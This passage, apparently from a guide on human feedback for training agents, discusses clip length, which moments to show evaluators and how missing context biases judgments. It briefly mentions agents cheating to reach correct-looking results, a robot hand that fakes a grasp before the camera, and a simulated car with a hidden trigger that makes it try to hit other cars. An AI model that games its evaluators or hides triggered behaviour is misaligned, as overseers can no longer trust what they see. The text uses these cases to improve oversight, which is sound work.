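On Square, the robot trained on whole-run labels was also the fastest. Kang and colleagues explain that speed at a given moment depends heavily on the stage of the task, because a robot moves faster when approaching an object than when inserting one. They tried to correct for this by comparing each moment only with others at a similar point in the run, but the labels still partly reflected the stage. A robot could also speed up from moment to moment without getting any closer to finishing.

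Software calculated all these labels, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the experiment can't show whether people judge runs better than moments. But human evaluators could cause the same problem. If they compare a clip of the cup robot crossing an empty room with a clip of it squeezing through a doorway, they may prefer the first only because that part of the task is easier.

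### Steps and whole runs of software agents

Text and software divide naturally into steps. In 2023, Lightman and others published PRM800K, a dataset that splits solutions to maths problems into steps of reasoning. Labels on the steps can show where a solution first goes wrong, while a label on the final answer only shows whether that answer is right.

The same choice arises for AI agents that operate a computer, where one run can take hundreds of steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent scores zero on its final result whether it fails at the first subgoal or the ninth. A final result can also look correct when the agent cheated to reach it.

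Several recent datasets show how well people agree on such judgments:

- **Whole runs.** For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether phone agents had completed their tasks, with two to four students per run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. About half the runs were successful, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77 (kappa is a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect).
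- **Steps towards a subgoal.** Wang and colleagues divided 305 computer tasks into subgoals. For each step of a run, evaluators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether the subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it.
- **The step that caused a failure.** In Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, 22 computer science students read failed runs with an average of 156 steps. They looked for the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired, and named the role responsible, since several agents often worked together.

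| Judgment | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole run succeeded | 88.4% (kappa about 0.77) |
| Which subgoal a step is aimed at | kappa 0.987 |
| Whether a step completes the subgoal | kappa 0.940 |
| Whether a step makes progress | kappa 0.869 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | kappa 0.847 |
| Which role caused the failure | 66.1% |
| Which step caused the failure | 40.3% |
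| Which step caused it, to within five steps | 50.3% |

People can agree very well about single steps if they know what each step is supposed to achieve, but agreeing on where a failure began is much harder. With 156 steps to choose from, two students would pick the same one by luck less than 1% of the time. The students matched more often than that, but 38.1% of their paired answers were more than 20 steps apart.

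The evaluators and tasks also differed, which probably explains part of the gap. Wang and colleagues used evaluators with at least six months' experience of similar work and removed tasks with unclear goals. Even so, progress could be ambiguous, for example when an agent added a feature to a program but introduced a bug.

The cause of a failure is hard to find partly because it often comes long before any visible problem. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents. In 78.1% of cases, the error became visible three or more steps after the agent made it, and the median delay was 17 steps. One agent had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order but failed to open the order history at step 3. The mistake became obvious only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

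An evaluator who saw only steps 20 to 30 of that run might have found nothing wrong. According to Hu and colleagues, a failed click shows up in the next screenshot, but planning or perception errors can stay hidden for much longer. These two kinds made up 57.3% of the original errors, so short excerpts are a poor way to look for the most common mistakes.

Single screenshots can be misleading too, at least for AI judges. In *iOSWorld* (2026), one AI judge assessed the full record of each phone agent's run, while another assessed each screenshot separately and kept the best result. The second judge agreed less with people (kappa of 0.51 to 0.61), mainly because it was too lenient. Keeping the best result may explain this, since one screenshot that looked successful was enough for the run to pass.

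### What one hour buys

Suppose a designer has one hour of an evaluator's time to spend on the cup robot, whose runs take 40 seconds. The evaluator might need 4 seconds to compare two frames, 5 seconds to compare two 2-second clips, and 45 seconds to compare two full runs shown side by side, including 5 seconds to answer after the videos end. That answering time is in line with results from the ordinary interface that Lyu and colleagues tested, where people took about 12 seconds to compare videos of up to 8 seconds.

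Suppose also that half the runs contain one spill, which is in view for half a second, and that the excerpts come from random moments:

| Material | Comparisons in an hour | Footage watched | Spills seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 900 | 1,800 still images | 11 |
| Two-second clips | 720 | 48 minutes | 45 |
| Full runs | 80 | 107 minutes | 80 |

Full runs show the most spills, and they also show whether the cup arrived. If the question is about something visible nearly all the time, such as how steadily the robot walks, the number of answers matters more. If both answers are equally likely and an evaluator is right with probability p, each answer provides

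1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. An answer that is always right provides 1 bit, so 80 perfect comparisons of full runs provide 80 bits. The 720 clips provide more than that if evaluators judge them correctly at least 70% of the time. If they judge the full runs correctly only 85% of the time, the clips need an accuracy of just 62%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that clips and runs measure the same quality.

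Evaluators can judge many fewer items an hour when they have to read what a software agent did. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) took about 8 to 12 minutes to look for hallucinations (false or invented content) in each run, or five to seven runs an hour. For *Counsel* (2026), people checked errors that AI judges had flagged. This took about 20 minutes per run on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved code, or two to three runs an hour.

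Labelling every step is slower still. Evaluators for OSWorld-Pro spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the full set of 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours, or over four minutes per label. AI judges could take over some of this work. The best one Wang and colleagues tested was nearly as accurate as people at recognising when an agent had completed a subgoal, for about $250 in total. It was much worse at judging whether a step made progress or whether a subgoal was feasible, so human time is better spent on those questions.

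### A rule for choosing

Use the shortest excerpt that contains the evidence for the answer and that evaluators can understand without having to puzzle over it. For the cup robot, this gives a different choice for each question:

| Question | What to show |
|---|---|
| Is the cup on the right table? | The final frame |
| Which robot walks more steadily? | Clips of a few seconds, from the same stage of the task |
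| Which robot spilled less? | Full runs |
| Where did the run go wrong? | The full run, divided into subgoals such as picking up the cup, crossing the room and putting it down |

A designer can use evaluators' answers to decide when to change the clip length. If many evaluators choose "can't tell", the clips are probably too short or leave out something important. If they often choose "tie", the designer can pair clips that differ more, or lengthen them if she expects a small but steady difference. If shorter clips don't make the answers quicker, there is no reason to cut them further.

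For a software agent, it makes sense to ask first whether the whole run succeeded, then label the steps only where the designer needs to know why a run failed. Evaluators should have a list of subgoals and the full record of the run, even when they judge one step at a time.

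## Choosing which moments to show

A designer who has settled on two-second clips still has to choose which parts of a run to show. A forty-second run of the cup robot contains twenty such clips. Most of them show it crossing open floor, and one or two might show it squeezing through a doorway with the water close to the rim. An evaluator could judge every clip she is shown correctly and still misjudge the robot overall, because her impression of it depends on which of the twenty she saw.

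### Openings, middles and endings

The easiest clip to cut is the opening, but with people the opening tends to be the least informative part. Carney and colleagues, whose evaluators rated students from clips of a five-minute first conversation, took the clips from the first, third or fifth minute. Averaged over clips of 5 to 60 seconds, the correlations with the standard were:

| Quality | First minute | Third minute | Fifth minute |
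|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Negative affect | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Neuroticism | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Openness | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Positive affect | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Intelligence | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Agreeableness | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The plain average of the eight is 0.17 for the first minute and 0.27 for each of the others. Position made no significant difference for neuroticism or agreeableness, and the last minute was the worst for openness. Carney and colleagues suggest that strangers are nervous at first, then relax, and may run out of things to say by the end.

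Position mattered most for very short clips. Evaluators learned nothing about extraversion from five seconds of the first minute (a correlation of 0.02), but five seconds of the third minute gave a correlation of 0.42. With 60-second clips, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.55. Position mattered least overall at 60 seconds, but it still made a significant difference for positive affect and intelligence. Only about 25 evaluators saw each combination of length and position, so the individual figures are rough.

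Murphy and Hall describe a similar pattern in studies that measured behaviour directly. In four sets of recordings, slices from the middle generally matched the whole interaction better than slices from either end. In counselling sessions, the best five-minute slices came after the first five minutes. But no part of a job interview was much better than another at predicting how employable the applicant seemed, and the first two minutes of technical support calls were informative about how the customer would feel afterwards.

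Carney and colleagues' explanation is nervousness, which doesn't apply to robots, but a robot's opening seconds can still be unrepresentative if every run starts in the same easy place and reaches the doorway later. It's safer to spread clips over the run. One study in Murphy and Hall's review divided counselling sessions of 20 to 30 minutes into four equal parts and drew random slices from each. Six two-minute slices represented the whole session well, and four did nearly as well.

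To estimate how many clips are enough, Murphy and Hall recommend the Spearman-Brown formula. If r is the correlation between one clip and another across the people or agents being compared, the reliability of the average of k clips is

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With r = 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.63 for four clips and 0.81 for ten. The formula assumes that the clips are interchangeable, so the 0.81 doesn't apply to ten clips that all come from the opening.

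### What random moments catch and miss

Biologists who watch animals have the same problem, since they can't record everything the animals do. Altmann (1974), in *Observational Study of Behavior*, compared their sampling methods. In instantaneous sampling, the observer notes what an animal is doing at preset moments, such as once a minute. In all-occurrences sampling, the observer watches continuously for a few chosen behaviours and records every instance. Showing an evaluator frames or very short clips from random moments is close to instantaneous sampling.

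The better method depends on what is being measured. In *A Comparison of Interval and Continuous Sampling Methods for Behavioral Observations*, Tacha, Vohs and Iverson distinguish how often a bird does something, how long it lasts and what share of its time it takes up. Momentary samples are good for measuring share of time. When researchers later checked such samples against other measures, the scores correlated very strongly with the share of time an activity took up but only moderately with how many times an hour it happened. An activity that fills 30% of the day turns up in about 30% of random moments, while one that is over in an instant rarely does. *Sampling methods in behavior research* recommends instantaneous sampling for activity budgets, and continuous recording if the behaviours are few and easy to measure.

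Suppose the cup robot stands idle 30% of the time and, on average once in ten minutes, lurches so briefly that the lurch can count as a single instant. Ten random two-second clips cover 20 seconds. If lurches come at random, the chance that at least one clip contains one is

1 − exp(−20/600) ≈ 0.03

The same clips also give an estimate of idle time, whose typical error (the standard error) shrinks as clips are added:

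| Random two-second clips | Chance of catching a lurch | Typical error in the idle share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 14 percentage points |
| 100 | 28% | 5 percentage points |
| 900 | 95% | 1.5 percentage points |

A hundred clips are plenty for describing how the robot spends its time, but they will probably miss the lurch. If none of them shows a lurch, a designer can rule out (at 95% confidence) only lurch rates above one every 67 seconds. At that rate, 45% of forty-second runs would contain at least one lurch.

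A random clip is more likely to reveal a brief event if the event leaves a trace. A spill takes half a second, but the puddle may stay in view for the rest of the run.

### Showing the moments that matter most

Instead of waiting for a telling moment to turn up, software can look for one. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed an algorithm that picks the moments at which the agent's choice makes the most difference. It uses Q-values, which are the agent's own estimates of the total future reward that follows each possible action:

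importance of a state = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

On open floor, the cup robot might rate all its actions between 8.8 and 9, which gives an importance of 0.2. In the doorway, it might rate going straight at 9 and swerving at −5, which gives an importance of 14. HIGHLIGHTS keeps the most important states and shows each one with the moments around it.

Amir and Amir trained three agents for different lengths of time on a version of Pac-Man, reaching average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. In the first experiment, 40 people watched five short clips of each of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. For example, if random clips led to the right choice 60% of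 the time, HIGHLIGHTS clips would do so 78% of the time.

The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. The researchers think this was because the best agent took more risks early on, and several participants described its play as risky.

The five clips HIGHLIGHTS selects can be near-copies of one situation, so Amir and Amir built a version that favours variety. In a second experiment with 48 people, this version helped most with the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart. The odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with the basic version.

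Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested a similar idea with two simulated drivers. One had trained for longer, and the other failed in a few simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of continuous driving from each driver. Those who saw random states rated the two drivers about equally. Those who saw critical states tended to rate the better driver higher, though not significantly so, and were significantly more inclined to take the wheel from the worse driver than from the better one. However, they also trusted both drivers more than the other groups did, in that they were less inclined to take over from either.

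Adding information about an agent's rewards can help people more than choosing better clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared HIGHLIGHTS with clips of frequently visited states, with and without graphs of the rewards behind each decision. The graphs did more to reveal an agent's priorities than the choice of clips did, although HIGHLIGHTS helped further when the agents' priorities differed only slightly.

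All these methods have the weakness of relying on the agent's own estimates. A robot that has never learned that spills are bad will give similar Q-values to careful and careless steps, so the algorithm won't select the moments before a spill. Poor agents most need checking, but Amir and Amir acknowledge that such agents may fail to recognise states that people consider important.

### Showing where two agents differ

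Highlights chosen separately for each agent can be a poor way to compare two agents. Two competent drivers may both consider a near-collision critical and brake, so their highlights look alike even if they drive very differently elsewhere.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) describes an algorithm that compares two agents by showing where they disagree. One agent acts while the algorithm checks what the other would have done. When their choices differ, the second agent follows its own choices for a few steps, which gives two continuations from the same starting point. The algorithm shows the evaluator the pairs whose results differ most, according to the two agents' combined estimates.

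They tested this on 74 people with three agents that played Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The best agent scored about twice as much as the other two. In all three pairings, people who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than people who saw highlights, who struggled. Some people in the highlights group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs.

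A second experiment, in which 45 people judged the driving styles of simulated cars, had mixed results. Highlights of a car trained to keep its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which made it look like the car trained to prefer that lane. Some clips of disagreements were misleading too, because the same car had an empty lane ahead, so it drove fast and seemed less considerate than it was.

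*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides the clearest case of people judging an excerpt well but the agent badly. In the study, 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a small board while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software switched to a new version of the agent, which was sometimes worse. Most participants then saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Depending on their group, they saw both versions on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

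People who saw the board they had corrected were the best at telling which version did better on that board. But when the new version was worse across all 18 test boards, they chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the board where the two versions differed most. An update can fix the situation someone complained about but cause problems in others, which a replay of that situation won't show.

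The 72.7% is probably higher than a designer could achieve in practice, because the software used the game's true scores to find the most revealing board. A designer who could calculate true scores for her own task wouldn't need evaluators. Amitai and Amir's method avoids this problem by using the agents' estimates, but it inherits any errors in those estimates.

### Mistaking the selection for the whole

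A set of dramatic moments could mislead evaluators about how an agent usually behaves. Amir and Amir noticed that some participants based their choice on a single event, and they recommended telling people how likely each situation is.

Telling people that an example is atypical may not stop it from influencing their judgment. In a 1980 experiment described in Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a story about a woman on welfare, telling some that she was typical of people on welfare and others that she was not. The story influenced both groups' opinions of people on welfare, and the warning made little difference. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* offers the general explanation that people lack the ability to recognise how a sample came about and correct for it, so a bias in the sample passes into their judgment.

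Opinions about welfare differ greatly from ratings of a robot, and an evaluator who watches hundreds of clips may correct for the selection better than someone who reads one story. Still, the studies of AI agents contain similar signs that a missing clip is much harder to notice than a bad one. In a separate experiment with 72 people, Huang and colleagues showed sets of critical states from the game Pong. People's trust fell sharply when a set contained a wrong move. It didn't fall significantly when the set left out a situation that the agent should have treated as critical, although a few more people may have wanted to take over from the agent.

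People also don't seem to feel that anything is missing from what they are shown. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, participants who compared the middle agent with the best one chose better with highlights than with random clips, but were about equally confident either way. Solomon and colleagues' participants were about equally satisfied whichever board they saw.

A written summary can draw on far more behaviour than anyone has time to watch. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model summarise 50 runs of an agent. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to a highlights video, but participants were no better at picking the right agent from three with the text than with the video. The text also needs checking, since experts could not match some of its statements to what they had seen.

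A more dependable remedy is to let evaluators judge clips and leave conclusions about the agent to software. Suppose doorways take up 5% of the cup robot's time. Evaluators see 100 clips from doorways and call 40 clumsy, then see 100 from everywhere else and call two clumsy. Someone who pooled the answers would conclude that the robot is clumsy 21% of the time. Weighting each group by its real share gives

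0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

An evaluator can't be expected to do this in her head, but one line of code can do it if the designer has recorded where each clip came from.

Selection also does less harm if the question is only about the clip. The answer to "Which robot spilled less during the clip?" doesn't depend on whether the clip is typical. But an evaluator asked "Which robot would you rather own?" may judge each robot's overall behaviour from how it handled a few doorways.

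### Random clips or disputed ones

In reward learning, the usual alternative to random selection is to ask people about the pairs for which several reward models' predictions differ most. These models differ in how highly they rate a behaviour, whereas Amitai and Amir's agents differ in which action they choose. Christiano and colleagues selected pairs this way and found that on some tasks it worked worse than random selection, perhaps because such pairs are often too close for people to judge.

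Selecting clips by disagreement also misses errors that all the reward models share. If every model has learned to count a hand in front of an object as a grasp, their predictions match, and the software never selects those clips for a person to judge. Random selection at least has a chance of showing the fake grasp to someone who can recognise it.

The table compares how each method affects an evaluator's impression of the agent. Its entries follow from how the methods work, and not all of them have been tested on people.

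| Source of the clips | What she mostly sees | What she may wrongly conclude | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | Ordinary behaviour | The agent never fails | Brief, rare events |
| Moments the agent rates as important | Tight spots and big chances | Every run is this eventful | Dangers the agent hasn't learned to recognise |
| Moments on which reward models disagree | Unfamiliar or borderline behaviour | The agent is erratic | Errors that all the models share |
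| Moments at which two agents act differently | Contrasts between them | The agents have little in common | Mistakes that both make |

### A sampling recipe

Field biologists don't rely on one method. Altmann describes noting an animal's nearest neighbours every five or ten minutes while following it continuously, and recording conspicuous events such as predation for the whole group at the same time. A designer can combine methods in a similar way. With an hour of an evaluator's time, or about 720 comparisons of two-second clips, she might do the following:

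1. Have software search all the footage for events it can detect, such as collisions and falls, and count them. Evaluators don't need to estimate how often these happen.
2. Spend half the hour on random clips, drawn evenly from the different stages of the task. The 720 clips in these 360 pairs add up to 24 minutes of footage, which has a 91% chance of including an event that happens once in ten minutes.
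3. Spend a quarter on moments that the agent rates as important or on which the reward models disagree, with a limit on how many can come from the same situation.
4. Spend the last quarter on the events the software found and on situations the designer is worried about, such as a person stepping into the robot's path. If too few exist in the footage, she can stage them.
5. Store the reason for choosing each clip and the share of the robot's time that such moments take up, so that software can weight the answers.

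Staged situations matter because some faults depend on a particular trigger. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used a simulated car that drove normally until a certain event and then tried to hit other cars. If the trigger never occurs in the footage, no method of selecting clips can reveal the fault.

The proportions are only a starting point. If random clips keep revealing problems that the targeted ones missed, the designer should show more random clips. If they reveal nothing new for several rounds, she can move some of that time to targeted clips, but she should never drop random clips entirely, because they are her only check on what the targeted search misses.

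## Missing context: what evaluators overlook and how much to show

A clip from the right moment can still mislead someone who doesn't know the circumstances around it. Suppose the cup robot stands still for two seconds. It may have frozen, its owner may have told it to wait, or a child may have run across its path just before the clip began. The clip looks the same in all three cases, so an evaluator who considers only what she can see will mark the robot down each time. Context neglect is the mistake of judging a clip without allowing for circumstances it doesn't show.

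In experiments, people often fail to notice that context is missing or to answer cautiously, which makes context neglect more harmful. Their judgments can stay biased even after the researchers have told them what they haven't seen.

### Knowing about a constraint without allowing for it

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked students to work out what another student really believed from a short text. In one experiment, the text was the opening statement for a college debate about Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some participants heard that the debater had chosen which side to argue, and others heard that the team's adviser had assigned it. They then estimated the debater's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The table shows the average estimates of 60 participants:

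| | Statement for Castro | Statement against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Adviser assigned the side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Participants who read an assigned statement for Castro understood that the debater had little choice, rating the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Knowing this only halved the gap between the two kinds of statement.

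Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate Jones and Harris's result, which the psychologist Lee Ross later named the fundamental attribution error. In-Mind's *Why do we so often ignore the influence of situations on behavior?* describes people's estimates of the writers' attitudes as the same whether or not the writers could choose which position to argue. Jones and Harris concluded only that people allow for constraints less than they should.

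The gap shouldn't necessarily be zero, since someone who produces good arguments for Castro on demand may have some sympathy for him. To reduce this problem, Jones and Harris ran another experiment in which the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments for and against racial segregation. The side he argued still strongly affected what listeners thought he believed, even when it was assigned to him. But he could ignore the list, so listeners may still have thought some of the arguments were his own.

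Carleton College's *Possible Explanations* reports that researchers have been replicating the effect for more than 30 years, including on other topics. Most of the participants were American college students, so it's less clear how strong the effect is elsewhere.

Some participants seem to have filled in what they didn't know with their own opinions. Among the seven who read an assigned statement for Castro without any preparation, their own attitudes correlated at 0.93 with those they attributed to the debater. The same correlation was 0.50 among ten people in an earlier experiment. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is worth checking for in feedback queries, because the answers of an evaluator who lacks context may reflect her own opinions more than the agent's behaviour.

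AI systems often act under constraints that evaluators can't see. A chatbot may argue for one side because its instructions require it, and a robot may move slowly because its owner has set a speed limit. The effect could be weaker for AI systems, because people might more readily believe that a machine is following orders than that a person is. These experiments didn't test that. Evaluators who are told about the speed limit will probably correct for it only partly. In the Castro experiment, even having participants write an assigned essay themselves made no systematic difference to their estimates. It is safer to compare two robots under the same speed limit, so that evaluators don't have to correct for it.

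### Half the evidence can feel like enough

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students short descriptions of six court cases. Some acted as jurors and voted after reading the arguments for both sides. The others read a summary of the facts, plus one side's arguments in four of the six cases, and guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The arguments added no new facts, and the researchers reminded these students with each case that the jurors had read more than they had.

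The students guessed 12.3 votes on average after reading only the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's. Jurors, who also had to guess how others had voted, averaged 11.3. Participants then gave a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true number. The average range was 10.4 votes wide after one side's arguments and 11.1 after both, so people who had read only one side were slightly more certain. They also became more certain from case to case, while the jurors became less certain. If evaluators react in the same way, someone who judges hundreds of clips without context may grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

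One-sided evidence didn't always make the guesses worse. The average error was 22 percentage points after the plaintiff's arguments, but after the defendant's it was 18, the same as for jurors. Even people who had read both sides overestimated the plaintiff's votes, and the defendant's arguments happened to push guesses the other way. A designer can't count on two errors cancelling like this.

Brenner and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They gave another 149 students one side of each of two cases, and asked half of them whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. This question reduced the difference between the average guesses of students who had read opposite sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students who were asked rated the unseen arguments as nearly equal in strength to the ones they had read, which suggests that the others had hardly thought about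 the missing side, rather than dismissed it.

People are even less likely to think about missing information if nobody mentions it. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Two other groups each read the neutral point and only one side's arguments.

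Of the people who read all the arguments, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only arguments for merging and 23% of those who read only arguments against. All three groups thought their information was about equally adequate. People who read half the arguments were more confident in their recommendation than people who read all of them, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65.

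Some people who had read only half the arguments later read the rest. About two-thirds kept their original recommendation, and their average confidence fell from 71 to 67. As a group, they now recommended merging about as often as people who had seen everything from the start. Late context is therefore better than none, but a designer who has the information should show it before the evaluator answers.

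An evaluator knows that a two-second clip shows only part of the behaviour, so she is more like the students who knew they had read one side. But she may not know which facts are missing, and unlike those students, she can't easily guess them from a summary. Asking "Could something before this clip explain what the robot is doing?" might help her in the same way as the question about the other side's arguments. Asking this on every query would take extra time, so it makes most sense for behaviour with several plausible explanations, such as stopping.

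### Slow motion changes the impression of intent

Slowing a clip down makes a brief event easier to see but hides how little time the agent had to react. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) describes experiments by Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse, in which people watched a video of a robbery that ended in a shooting. Those who saw it in slow motion were more likely to think the robber had fired intentionally. Telling people how much time had really passed reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

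Caruso and his colleagues used the answers to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. With the video at normal speed, 39 juries would have been unanimous for conviction before deliberating, compared with 150 in slow motion. The difference for a single viewer is much smaller. If each juror independently favours conviction with probability p, all 12 favour it with probability p¹², so an increase in p from about 76% to about 85% is enough to raise the number of unanimous juries from 39 to 150.

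*Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) reports a similar effect with four basketball fouls shown at full, half and quarter speed. Participants rated the fouls as more intentional at quarter speed than at full speed, while half speed made no significant difference. About half of the 102 participants saw a label with the playback speed. Those who did gave lower ratings overall, but their ratings rose just as much when the video slowed down.

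Studies of professional referees gave less consistent results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees tended to choose harsher penalties after slow-motion clips. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* (Mather and Breivik, 2020) found no general bias when 80 elite English officials judged 60 incidents. The officials called 53.8% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% in real time, which was not a significant difference. Slow motion made offences that had earned a yellow card look less serious and those that had earned a red card look more serious, which made the two easier to tell apart.

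Mather and Breivik point out that the sports experiment by Caruso and his colleagues used a single American football tackle and non-experts recruited online. In their own comparison, every clip lasted six seconds, which at quarter speed covers only a second and a half of play. Officials who watched in slow motion therefore also saw less of the build-up, which complicates the comparison.

These studies show that playback speed can change judgements of intent, but they can't establish which speed gives the right answer, since nobody knows what the players were thinking. Football's rule-makers recommend slow motion for facts, such as the point of contact, and normal speed for judging how intense a challenge was. The same division would suit the cup robot. Slow motion can show whether the cup touched the door frame, but an evaluator should watch at normal speed to judge whether the robot hesitated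 or took enough care.

### The same material with and without context

The clearest test of whether context matters is to have people judge similar material with and without it. In 2018, a machine translation system appeared to match professional translators on Chinese news when evaluators judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that single sentences hid the machine's mistakes. They asked eight professional translators to compare human and machine translations of both sentences and whole articles. Four judged which version expressed the original meaning better, and the other four, who saw only the translations, judged which was better English.

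| Question and material | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% | 0.14 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% | 0.13 |
| English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% | 0.13 |
| English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% | 0.32 |

When judging meaning, translators preferred the human translation to the machine translation for 46% of single sentences and 58% of whole articles, leaving out ties. The 46% was not significantly different from an even split, but it leaned towards the machine, so collecting more judgments of single sentences probably wouldn't have revealed the preference that appeared with whole articles.

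One article was about a new app called "WeChat Move the Car". The human translator used this name throughout, while the machine translated it three ways, including "Twitter Move Car". Someone who sees only one sentence can't notice that the name keeps changing.

Measuring agreement between translators would not have exposed the problem. With context, they agreed more about the quality of the English but almost the same amount about meaning, where context changed the result most. They recognised 162 of the 168 test items in which one version was nonsense, so carelessness doesn't explain their disagreement. Läubli and colleagues suggested that the translators differed over what makes a translation better, since the instructions didn't explain how serious each kind of error was.

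The comparison can't show how many verdicts changed on the same text, because most of the sentences came from different articles than those the translators judged whole. It also assumes that the human translations really were better. The machine translated each sentence separately, so a system that considers the whole article might not make the same mistakes.

Context changed fewer verdicts in a study of online comments. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos and colleagues had one group of evaluators judge whether comments were toxic without context. Another group also saw the discussion title and the comment being replied to, and called more comments toxic overall. Context made some comments seem worse and others more innocent, and in one experiment it reversed the verdict on about 5% of comments.

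Even a few wrong judgments can matter if software learns from them. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) tested Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, against ratings from people who had seen the parent comment. Perspective's errors were larger on comments whose ratings depended more on the parent, probably because it had learned from evaluators who saw comments on their own. A reward model that learns from clips without context could likewise do worst where context matters most.

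Evaluators can't settle some disagreements from the material alone. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), evaluators were initially unanimous about the toxicity of only 66% of speech samples, although they agreed on about 85% when correcting transcripts. They couldn't tell whether one insult was a joke, or whether some speakers were being abusive or just reading aloud. After long discussions, they reached consensus on all but one sample, but they still had no way to know whether the speaker had been joking.

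The closest evidence on chatbots comes from a 2024 study by Clemencia Siro and others, who asked crowd workers to rate replies from dialogue systems after seeing different amounts of the preceding conversation. Workers who saw less of the conversation gave more positive ratings. Showing workers the whole conversation improved their relevance ratings but made their usefulness ratings more ambiguous. When workers saw only the user's first message, their ratings were similar to those based on the whole conversation and took much less effort.

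### What the camera didn't show

A longer clip doesn't help if it never shows the missing fact. Evaluators watching the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object could see the hand and the object but not the distance between them.

A simple calculation shows why this is hard to spot. Suppose the object is one metre from the camera and the hand is ten centimetres closer. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so the hand looks

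1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11

times as large as it would beside the object. An evaluator would have to know exactly how big the hand should look to notice a difference of 11%. A camera at the side would show a ten-centimetre gap.

OpenAI solved the problem with white lines instead of a second camera. Evaluators could also have spotted the fake grasp from a touch sensor reading or from a longer clip, provided the clip showed the robot trying to lift the object and not just more of the motionless hand.

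A different view isn't always useful. Half of Mather and Breivik's officials saw only wide views of the football incidents and the other half saw only close-ups from another angle, but the view had no significant effect on how they judged contact, intent or the right penalty. A second camera is worth the extra viewing time if it can help evaluators distinguish between explanations that look the same from the first, such as a hand around an object and a hand in front of it.

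### What context costs

The most obvious drawback of showing more context is the extra time it takes. The articles in the translation study contained about eight sentences each, so evaluators would have to read about eight times as much text to give as many verdicts on articles as on sentences.

When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed evaluators more of the preceding comments in preliminary tests, the evaluators tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers went back to showing only the parent comment and asked whether it was less toxic, more toxic or as toxic as the comment being judged. Evaluators had to read the context to answer, much as the question about the other side's arguments made students think about the case they hadn't read.

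If context rarely changes the verdict, each correction takes a lot of extra reading time. Suppose evaluators take 10 seconds to judge a comment alone and 20 seconds to judge it with its parent, and that context changes the verdict on 50 of 1,000 comments. Reading the parents of all 1,000 comments adds 10,000 seconds, or 200 seconds for each changed verdict.

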